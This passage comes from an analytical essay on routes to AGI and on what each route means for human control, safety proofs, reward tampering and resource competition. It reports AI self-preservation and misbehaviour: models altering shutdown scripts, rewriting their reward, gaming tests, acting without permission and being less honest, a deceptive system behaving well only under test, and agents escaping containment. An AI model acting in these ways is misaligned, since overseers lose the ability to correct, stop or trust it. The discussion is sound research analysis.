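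IQ scores lose their meaning at that point. IQ ranks people against one another, and a score of 230 would be so rare that we would expect nobody who has ever lived to have it. No test can show what such a person could do.

The history of breeding gives little support to Landgrebe and Smith's claim that biology could not yield superintelligence. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for oil. The original kernels contained about 5% oil, and after a century of selection one strain had about 20%, far more than any plant in the starting population. Intelligence may be harder to increase than oil content, because a brain has to fit through the birth canal, remain mentally stable and run on the energy available from food. But nobody knows where the limits on intelligence lie, and showing that biological superintelligence is impossible would require knowing them.

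Biologists have raised healthy mice from eggs made entirely in a dish, but when a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells and fertilised them in 2025, the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The scores would also become less reliable with each round of selection, because they reflect how variants occur together in today's population, and selection would break up those combinations. A laboratory that selected for ten rounds would not learn whether it had made a mistake until the children grew up.

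Gene editing would change the DNA directly. Most of the known variants each change IQ by well under one point, so a useful change would need hundreds of accurate edits. Many variants in a genetic score also merely sit near the ones that affect intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had targeted a single gene, and the edits came out unevenly.

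Single genes can still have large effects on the brain. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans, into marmoset monkeys. The foetuses grew a larger cortex with folds, which marmosets normally lack. The researchers ended the pregnancies for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the monkeys would have been cleverer.

### A biointelligence explosion?

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects people to rewrite their own genes and to get better at it as they become more intelligent. They would edit single genes at first and later hundreds at a time, using ordinary AI software to simulate the results. These edits would change adults, so people wouldn't have to wait for a new generation, as they would with embryo selection. Pearce thinks that changing only the genes that parents pass on would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

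Pearce's own example shows why even the faster version would be slow. In 1999 researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same change could add a variant of another gene that dulls pain, but he admits that such corrections soon multiply. He also concedes that trials would take decades and that controlled ones may be impossible, because no two people except identical twins have the same genes. Software can improve itself quickly only because a programmer can test a change today and undo it tomorrow, whereas a biohacker has only one brain to experiment on and must wait years for the results.

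Brain–computer interfaces don't require genetic changes. The company Neuralink put its first implant, with about a thousand electrodes, into a patient in 2024. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues used electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly to turn her attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. Healthy people already have a fast link to computers through their eyes and hands, and adding another would require opening the skull. If the computer did most of the thinking, the result would owe more to trained AI than to biology. Solé and colleagues take a similar view of hybrids. In their account, a person and a chatbot that learn from each other can now form a hybrid without being physically attached.

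### The claim that only organisms can be generally intelligent

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that only biology can produce general intelligence. General intelligence, they say, depends on noticing affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a back. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and no rule derives one use from another, since knowing that it opens tins doesn't imply that it wedges doors. They argue that an algorithm can work only with possibilities somebody has already defined, so only an organism can discover a truly new use.

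Jaeger and colleagues developed the argument in 2024 in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*. Before anyone can solve a problem, they have to pick out what matters from countless things that don't. If picking out what matters were itself a well-defined problem, something would already have had to pick out what matters in order to define it, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms escape this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, whereas a computer has nothing at stake. Sugar matters to a bacterium, for example, because the bacterium dies without it.

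The step about algorithms is weak. Every use of a screwdriver is a series of hand movements, and a robot's possible movements are easy to list even if the uses are not. Suppose a robot arm has ten motors with ten settings each. It can be in any of 10¹⁰ positions at each moment, and if it can wedge a door with a screwdriver, some sequence of those positions does it. The programmer doesn't have to think of this use, but the robot needs a way to find the right sequence without trying them all, and to recognise that a door which stays open is useful. That is very hard, but people face the same difficulty with their own muscles.

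There is also evidence that programs can find uses that nobody gave them. The models that did well in the ARC-AGI-3 games had to work out what each object did. Roli and his colleagues could object that the programmers defined each game's small, fixed set of buttons in advance. But the distinction between buttons and uses applies here too, because the programmers did not tell the models what the buttons were good for.

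The need to survive may explain where goals come from in nature, but that doesn't mean goals can come from nowhere else. A chess program has nothing at stake and still singles out the threatened queen, because its score reflects what matters in chess. No such score covers the whole of life, which is the gap Roitblat identifies when he says that people do the work of defining problems. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can fill it. Josh Bongard and Michael Levin argued in 2021 that the line between organisms and machines is out of date, because biologists now build living things to order and engineers build machines that learn. Being alive isn't sufficient for general intelligence either, since the living cultures that played Pong seemed to need to relearn the game in every session.

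If the claim is nevertheless right, it would rule out AGI in the form of a conventional program, but not an artificial organism. Roli and his colleagues limit their conclusion to AI as researchers currently pursue it. On this view, the self-replicating machines of Schulz and Hastings, or a successor to the brain organoid, would be better candidates for AGI than any program running in a data centre, and their makers would have no mathematical description of intelligence to work from.

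### What the makers would still have to describe

Biological routes to general intelligence still use mathematics, but none of them requires anyone to explain what intelligence is. Embryo selection needs statistics on a huge number of people to produce a polygenic score, a model that predicts one trait, though poorly for any individual. Selection can rely on correlations between genetic variants and the trait, while gene editing demands more biology because researchers must know which variants cause the effect. Training neural tissue requires a code for getting information in and out, and a rule for when to reward the tissue. Brain interfaces need a program that decodes brain activity, which researchers usually train on recordings from the patient.

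The lack of a theory costs time, because the makers have to try something and wait. The table shows how long one attempt takes.

| Route | What the makers have to describe | Time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons on a chip | Signals, feedback and the goal of the task | About 3 months to grow, up to 6 months of use |
| Embryo selection | Average effects of genetic variants | About 20 years until the child is an adult |
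| Repeated selection in culture | The same, for combinations of variants nobody has yet seen | Months per round if it works, then about 20 years |
| Gene editing in embryos | Which variants cause an effect | About 20 years |
| Trained AI | Architecture, data, objective and update rule | Weeks to months |

If parents choose an embryo at the end of 2026, the child will leave school in about 2045, perhaps with a few extra IQ points. In the six months from March to September 2026, roughly the lifetime of one CL1 culture, the best score by a trained system on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7%. A company can also copy a successful trained system onto thousands of machines the same day, while each new culture has to grow and learn for itself.

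This doesn't prove that training will reach general intelligence first, because it could stall on obstacles that biology has already overcome. Slower methods would then have time to catch up, and children born after several rounds of selection might work out what was missing. But the biological routes also depend on progress in AI. Pearce relies on software to work out which combinations of genes are safe, and an AI that could predict how hundreds of genetic changes would affect a human mind would already have solved one of the hardest problems in biology.

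## What would each route mean for human control?

Even if people can build AGI without a theory of intelligence, they may want one to control it. Whoever is responsible for an AGI will want to know how it will behave before they switch it on, and to be able to inspect it, stop it and correct its faults. The law may also limit what they can do to it.

| | Designed from theory | Trained or evolved software | Emulated brain | Cultured neurons | Altered people |
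|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know in advance | Whatever the theory covers | Average error, but little about particular behaviour | Roughly how the original person behaves | Very little | Mostly ordinary human nature |
| Inspect | The code and the reason for each part | Every weight, but the meaning of few | Every simulated neuron, but the meaning of few | Signals at the electrodes | Speech and behaviour; brain scans with consent |
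| Pause | Yes, if the makers control every copy | Yes, if the makers control every copy | Yes, but perhaps wrongly | No, the cells need constant life support | No |
| Copy | Exactly | Exactly | Exactly | Only the genes | Only the genes |
| Correct | Rewrite the code | Retrain, or go back to an earlier version | Edit, or go back to an earlier version | Train again, with no earlier version to restore | Teach and persuade |
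| Lawfully do | Most things an owner may do with software | Most things an owner may do with software | Unsettled | Much, under the rules for human tissue | Little without consent |

### What a proof of safety needs

An engineer who designed an AGI from principles might hope to prove it safe before running it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what this would require. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it won't.

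A robot that delivers meals in a hospital might have the safety specification that it must never be moving when it touches a person. According to the world model, the robot travels at 1 metre per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, while nobody nearby moves faster than 3 metres per second. The robot therefore needs 0.6 seconds to stop and covers 0.35 metres in that time, while a person can cover 1.8 metres. Together that is 2.15 metres, so if the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 2.2 metres, it will always have stopped before they touch.

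This proof covers a set of possible human behaviours, such as a nurse walking past or a child running straight at the robot, without predicting which will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an AGI.

The proof also doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its route. A neural network that nobody understands could choose it, provided the network can't override the brakes. So some guarantees about a system don't require a theory that explains it. Such a theory isn't sufficient for a guarantee either, because the engineer also needs a correct description of the surroundings. If the floor is wet, the brakes may take longer to stop the robot, and the proof no longer applies.

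Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. A guarantee for a long-lived AGI would require a world model that is either extremely accurate or conservative enough to allow for its own errors.

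Landgrebe and Smith would say that nobody can build a good enough model of the world at large. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is weak because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's knowledge might also consist of billions of weights that nobody can check.

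Theory has made other technologies safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering knowledge later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders can state what they want in terms of loads and spans, and nobody can yet write a comparable specification for a general-purpose mind.

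### Why a theory of the agent leaves out what people want

The hospital robot's specification is easy to write because touching someone is a physical event. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such cases with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the listener's circumstances and what happens afterwards, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An engineer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

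Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications ends with one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". A complete theory of intelligence wouldn't provide such a specification. AIXI's formula completely describes an ideal agent, but the reward comes from outside the formula, so the same agent would cure patients or poison them depending on which brought more reward.

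Goodhart's law applies when designers reward an AI for a simple substitute for what people want. If they reward a robot for each meal it delivers, it may get the most reward by leaving trays in empty rooms.

Engineers can also try to make a machine learn what people want by watching them. Suppose it sees a woman take the bus to work every day. She may enjoy the bus, or she may be unable to afford a taxi. Both explanations fit every journey she makes, so watching more journeys won't show which is right. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most data sources have this problem, even with unlimited data.

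Asking her would help, and one line of research tries to give machines a reason to ask. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine have the same goal but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

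If the machine asks first and she vetoes the action whenever it would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by asking. This reason to ask disappears if the machine becomes certain that it knows what she wants, even if it is mistaken.

### Agents that interfere with their own reward

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with the process that rewards it, with catastrophic results. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument in *The Decoder* with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The number on the box has always matched the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper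 with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 turns left, and the experiment costs it one turn's reward. If p is the probability that the camera is what counts, the experiment is worthwhile when

p × 999 × (1 − 0.6) > 0.6

which holds for any p above about 1 in 670. The agent would therefore try the paper even if it thought the trick very unlikely to work. Since its reward really does come through the camera, the trick works, and the agent loses interest in the box. From then on it has a reason to protect the camera from anyone who might take the paper away. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would eventually take resources that people need to survive.

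The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent can form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person can.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that the camera is what counts.
- The experiment costs it little.
- If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably achieve it.
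- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win.

The last two turn a fault in a machine into a danger to everyone, and they are the hardest to test. Designers can try to break the others. For example, with only ten turns left, p would have to exceed 1 in 6 for the experiment to be worthwhile, so an agent that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to try it. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments could ban agents that operate around people and use extensive computation for long-term planning.

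*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter also co-wrote, describes ways of removing the incentive. In one, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. If that function counts cups of tea, the agent gives a low score to any plan that only rewrites the function to always return the maximum, because the plan makes no tea. For the same reason, the agent might resist people who wanted to correct the function, so the designers have to remove that incentive too. They also have to protect the function's inputs, such as a camera feed, since an agent that can't gain by changing the function may still gain by falsifying what goes into it.

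In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system need not come to pursue the reward itself. Likewise, in the two-weight language model, the error changed the weights without becoming the model's goal. Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely if they earned reward, whereas Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent that predicts its future rewards and plans to maximise them, as AIXI does.

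Cohen answers that a system which has to succeed in an unfamiliar game must work out what earns points and then pursue it, regardless of how it was trained. Models did this in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a system could try to win a game without trying to control its own training signal.

In a later post as TurnTrout, Turner distinguishes raising the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. He says current models often find unintended ways to score well but show little sign of pursuing reward for its own sake. When Anthropic ran an experiment that nudged its model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Still, Turner thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already read about reward before training with rewards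 begins, and that training could strengthen thoughts about it.

The dispute shows one advantage of having a theory. Because AIXI has an exact definition, researchers can work out how it would go wrong without building it. For a trained model, they have to run experiments to find out whether it seeks reward, and the answer may change with the next model.

### What makers learn about a trained system only afterwards

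Testing a trained system is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. A system that causes serious harm in one task in a million has a 37% chance of completing a million test tasks without causing any. Developers would need about three million harmless tasks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, and they would have to assume that real tasks resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only then.

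OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. Correction by trial and error works only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

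A new version can also be worse than the old one. TheZvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. Nobody had trained it to be deceptive, and nobody could predict the fault from the training recipe. But OpenAI could withhold the model and train another from the same base, which is not possible with a child.

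Because a trained model's weights reveal so little, developers also read the reasoning that some models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The written reasoning is useful as long as it reflects what the model will do. If developers penalised models for writing down bad intentions, the models might stop writing them down. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore advises developers to hide this reasoning from the automatic graders used in training.

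The same guidelines, which OpenAI published in September 2026, call for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can combine test results, proofs and monitoring, so a safety case requires less than a full formal guarantee. Even so, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

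By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, but wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. It relies heavily on containment instead, and trains its most advanced models without live access to the internet. Containment can also fail, as it did in 2026 when AI agents got past their developers' restrictions and attacked outside organisations.

Developers can switch off a trained system, copy it or restore an earlier version, as long as they control every copy. Once a company publishes the weights or someone steals them, the company can't switch off or restore the copies other people hold. Artificial evolution raises similar problems, and it may also change the system's whole design, so that what engineers learned about one version doesn't apply to its descendants.

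### Emulated people

The makers of a brain emulation would have an advantage over other software developers because they could have met the person whose brain it copies. If she was patient and honest, an accurate emulation would probably start out patient and honest too, so its makers wouldn't need a theory of honesty or a formula for what people want.

But nobody knows how her character would hold up in such unusual conditions. If her emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, it would live through more than five years in a weekend, and its opinions could change before its supervisors returned on Monday. It would also have to get used to being one of thousands of copies.

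Makers could use exact copies for safety by testing one copy, restoring an earlier version if something went wrong, and comparing the two versions. They could also misuse this power by deleting every version that refused an order. In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that copies of one emulation might trust each other far more than ordinary people do, and might even accept deletion for the good of the group. An organisation of such copies could be easier to direct than a human workforce, but harder for opponents to divide.

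Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded in 2013 that brain emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow enough to make its effects gradual. They also thought, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscience fully understood them might be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start. So a better theory of the brain could make emulation more dangerous. Someone who understood a brain well enough to edit an emulation's loyalties would have more control over it, but other people would have less reason to trust that person or the emulation.

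In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation over other kinds of AI. People would understand its abilities better, it might inherit human motives, and its arrival might lead to slower change. He also described two dangers. Research on emulation might first produce AI that used some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's character, which he thought could be less safe than AI designed from scratch. Emulations might also go on to build another kind of AI, in which case humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

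Pausing an emulation is technically easy, but whether it is acceptable depends on whether the emulation is a person and whether it agreed. In 2014 Sandberg proposed that people should assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. By that rule, switching off a human emulation without its consent and never running it again would be comparable to killing someone. Existing law offers no clear answer, because it protects living humans and treats software as property.

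### Control over living minds

A culture of neurons is easy to confine but hard to inspect or correct. The CL1 has up to about 14,000 neurons for every electrode. Its makers can't save a trained culture and restore it later. They can freeze stem cells and grow more neurons with the same genes, but the new neurons won't have the connections the old ones formed in training. They also can't pause a culture, because it dies if its life support stops.

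Small cultures of neurons pose little danger to their makers, and nobody knows whether they have motives. If a culture ever approached human abilities, its makers would face a moral problem before a control problem. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed in 2024 treating a brain organoid as possibly sentient if it develops a working brainstem that regulates cycles of sleep and waking. An AGI in a dish would surely raise stronger concerns. A laboratory could no longer treat such a system as equipment if it needed permission to keep the system alive, experiment on it or let it die.

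An altered animal would also need food and care. Its owner could confine it, but animal-welfare law limits what else the owner may do to it. An animal with human abilities would have a claim to much more protection.

Altered people already have that protection. A child from a selected embryo has the same rights as any other child, and as an adult can refuse to be studied, leave a job or disagree with whoever paid for the selection. Most legal restrictions apply earlier, to the people who would alter the embryo. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with policies on the subject prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, though a few of the 75 allowed exceptions. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had edited the twin girls' embryos, to three years in prison.

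Altered people would have mostly familiar motives. Genetic variants linked to more schooling are also linked to a slightly higher risk of bipolar disorder and anorexia. There is no evidence that selecting for intelligence would make people kinder.

Humans are general intelligences that nobody can fully explain or predict, but societies manage them through upbringing, law, reputation and the fact that any one person is fairly weak. This is good evidence that people can have some control over a mind without a mathematical description of it. But these methods work partly because people can't make a thousand copies of themselves overnight, and because nobody is far cleverer than everyone else put together. The same methods would work quite well for people with slightly higher IQs, but could fail for an AGI that can be in many places at once.

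### Would cleverer people make AGI safer?

Bostrom thought the route could affect how much control people have at the end. All the routes might eventually lead to machines far more intelligent than humans, since cleverer people would be better at building AI. But they might also be better at foreseeing the dangers and designing a safe machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. He has proposed stopping AI development and using the time to raise human intelligence.

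Even a small rise in average IQ could greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. But if only one child in a hundred gained those 5 points, the number above 145 would rise by less than 2%.

The main objection is that the gain would come too late. Children born from embryos selected now would start doing research around 2050. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this only if governments can stop AI development for decades.

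Cleverer researchers might also speed up dangerous AI as much as safety work. Bostrom argues that they would help safety more, because builders can make AI more capable by trial and error, whereas safety requires people to foresee problems before a powerful system exists. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is partly evidence against this, since the company improved its safety measures by learning from failures. Foresight would matter more for a failure that nobody could recover from. Even the cleverest researchers would also have to persuade governments and companies to listen to them.

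### Does complexity rule out guarantees?

The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten wrote that people build things they don't understand all the time, so the complexity Landgrebe and Smith describe may not prevent AGI. The reviewer suggested it might instead prevent AI alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people want, because intelligent systems will always "defy attempts at formal safety guarantees".

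The two conclusions share only part of their reasoning.

| Premise | "AGI is impossible" | "Safety guarantees are impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating the human mind is the only way to build AGI (A2) | Needed | Not needed |
| An emulation requires a model that predicts the whole system (B1) | Needed | Not needed |
| Nobody can build such a model of a complex system (B2) | Needed | Needed |
| The human brain is a complex system (B3) | Needed | Needed only for AGI made from living brains |
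| An AGI, or an AGI together with its surroundings, is a complex system | Not needed | Needed |
| A safety guarantee requires a model that predicts the whole system | Not needed | Needed |

The reviewer's version avoids A2, the weakest premise of the original, since trained systems don't have to emulate anyone. But it can't reuse B3 unchanged, because B3 concerns brains. Landgrebe and Smith classify all software as logic systems, so by their account an AGI running on a computer wouldn't be a complex system. Anyone who accepts their classification has to base the reviewer's conclusion on the AGI's surroundings, which include people, markets and the weather. Living tissue fits the argument better, because it is a complex system by any of their tests.

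The last premise in the table is false as a general claim. The hospital robot has a safety guarantee even though the people around it are complex systems, because the proof assumes only a limit on how fast they can move. Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore can't rule out every such guarantee, even if B2 is true.

Some limits on an AGI may not require a model of it. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* proposes building barriers out of problems that no computer can solve quickly, as cryptographers do. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10⁵¹ years to get through half, however intelligent it was. It therefore couldn't guess the key unless there is a shortcut, and the widely held belief that there isn't one is unproven. The machine could still trick someone into handing over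 the key. A proof that ruled this out would have to cover how people respond to a persuasive machine, which is hard to put limits on.

The reviewer's conclusion is most plausible for broad promises, such as that an AGI will never harm anyone's interests while advising governments or running a company. In such cases the safety specification is vague, and the AGI's effects depend on how millions of people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a given specification, probably nothing else can ensure it either.

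An AGI might be aligned even if it is too complex for anyone to prove it, just as most surgeons mean well though their patients have no proof. The reviewer's argument therefore supports the claim about guarantees better than the claim about alignment. But patients can rely on long experience of surgeons. Surgeons also can't copy themselves, and a bad one can harm only a limited number of people. The makers of a new kind of AGI would have to decide how much to let it do before they had any such experience.

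## Would humans and each kind of AGI compete for the same resources?

An AGI outside its makers' control would worry other people much less if it had no use for anything they need. The usual reason to expect conflict is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and time. Getting these resources is therefore an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent seeks because it helps with something else, as most people seek money.

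### Why a chess robot would want electricity

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such aims "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines.

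The argument that an AGI would seek resources applies to any agent with goals, whatever it is made of. Omohundro says it makes no difference whether a robot's intelligence comes from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A brain organoid with a goal and some way to act on it would have the same reasons to acquire resources. Its material would affect only which resources it wanted.

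Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012. He wrote that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) turned part of this into a theorem by defining power as the ability to achieve many different goals. Suppose an agent must choose between a left door, behind which someone switches it off, and a right door, which lets it pick any of three other outcomes. If the agent's goal gives each of the four outcomes a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is the better choice for three-quarters of goals. With 99 outcomes behind the right door, it is better for 99% of goals.

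### Useful things that agents leave alone

Developers don't choose goals at random, and an agent can decline something useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

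To show that AI models can weigh one aim against another, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model may answer well in a conversation but behave differently during a long task.

The comparison with people also supports the other side. Most people would never rob a bank, but people have cleared forests for farmland and driven many species to extinction. They wished those species no harm, but they wanted the land and gave little weight to what lived there. An AGI that wanted resources on a large scale and valued human welfare only slightly could do the same to humans.

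Other theoretical work finds a real but limited tendency for agents to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent's options often can't be usefully ranked by power. For example, a fortune and a seat in parliament each open up opportunities that the other doesn't, so knowing that an agent seeks power doesn't tell us which it will choose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that a rational agent with random desires would tend to preserve those desires and to leave less to chance. That supports part of Omohundro's list but falls well short of predicting a takeover.

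Experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down have been hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. Some models altered the script, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority over the maths, and the models complied. So the models may have been trying to finish the problems rather than to survive. But Omohundro's robot would reason the same way, since it resists shutdown only so that it can keep playing chess.

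### Does a competitor need a will?

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence* that no machine will ever want anything or have a will, because nobody can model the will mathematically. They add that a will couldn't evolve in machines either, because nobody can recreate the environment in which humans evolved or the hominids that lived in it.

Jonathan Simon ends *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* by warning that some computer systems might outperform people at the tasks that bring power, even if there are limits to how well a computer can cope with the world. He points to chimpanzees, which are stronger than people and better at climbing, but whose survival now depends largely on what people decide. Similarly, an AI might lack much of human intelligence and still beat people at trading, persuasion or breaking into computers. Landgrebe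 and Smith replied that seeking power requires a will, and that chimpanzees have one but computers never can.

But competition doesn't require a will. A tree that outgrows its neighbours takes their light and can kill them. Landgrebe and Smith's own essay describes plants, animals and refrigerators as systems that run on energy from outside. A plant competes because it collects its own energy and makes more plants, whereas a refrigerator stops when its owner unplugs it. Competition from machines therefore depends on whether they can supply and reproduce themselves.

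Drawing on biology, Hossaini argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025) that intelligence alone doesn't motivate anything, and that organisms act independently because they have to maintain themselves. A simple robot that could make its own replacements might therefore do widespread harm without being intelligent, as invasive zebra mussels do. He proposes standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to detect any that do.

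No robot is close to reproducing itself, because making one advanced chip takes the work of thousands of companies. Software can already copy itself, but it runs on hardware and electricity that people provide. So when a data centre and a town need the same power today, the people who run the data centre are competing with the people who live in the town.

### When can two competitors coexist?

Ecologists have a simple model for competitors that have no will. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. If N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of two populations, they change at the rates

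dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

Here r is how fast a population grows when it has plenty of room, and K is the size at which it would level off if it were alone. α and β represent the overlap in needs. If α is 0.2, each member of population 2 holds back population 1 a fifth as much as an extra member of population 1 would. If α is 0, population 2 has no effect on population 1.

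To find out whether population 1 can survive, suppose it is very small and population 2 has grown to its limit, K₂. Population 1 grows only if the first bracket is positive, which means K₁ > αK₂. The same reasoning applies to population 2, so the two coexist if

αK₂ < K₁ and βK₁ < K₂

Their sizes then settle at

N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ) and N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁) / (1 − αβ)

In the table, population 1 would level off at 100 on its own, and the overlap is the same in both directions.

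| | Low overlap | High overlap | Low overlap, larger rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| K₁ and K₂ | 100 and 150 | 100 and 150 | 100 and 600 |
| αK₂, which must be below K₁ | 30 | 135 | 120 |
| βK₁, which must be below K₂ | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Final sizes | 73 and 135 | 0 and 150 | 0 and 600 |

Both populations survive at somewhat reduced sizes when overlap is low, but population 1 dies out when overlap is high. It also dies out in the last column, where overlap is still low, because the other population has become so large. Having different needs from an AGI would therefore protect people only while the AGI's total demand stayed limited.

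If both inequalities fail, whichever population gets established first usually excludes the other. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an agent has a related reason to hurry, because early access to a resource lets the agent keep others from using it.

The model assumes that the populations can only grow and consume. But two farmers who need the same river can agree to share it, or one can buy the other's water or sue for it. Trade can make α negative, because each side is then better off with the other around. People and companies also invent new ways to use resources, so K isn't fixed. The model is therefore a poor guide to an AGI that keeps agreements and respects property. It better describes software that copies itself unsupervised, or an AGI powerful enough to ignore the courts.

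### What silicon and living bodies need

An AGI on silicon chips would need electricity, metals, cooling and land. People need food, fresh water and a habitable climate.

At about 20 watts each, the brains of the world's 8.2 billion people use

20 W × 8.2 billion = 164 gigawatts

or about 1,440 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, a third as much, and most of it went on ordinary computing such as storage and video. In 2025 the International Energy Agency forecast that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030. A brain can't live without a body, though, and a whole person uses around 100 watts. On that basis, humanity consumes about 7,200 TWh of food energy a year, 15 times what the data centres used.

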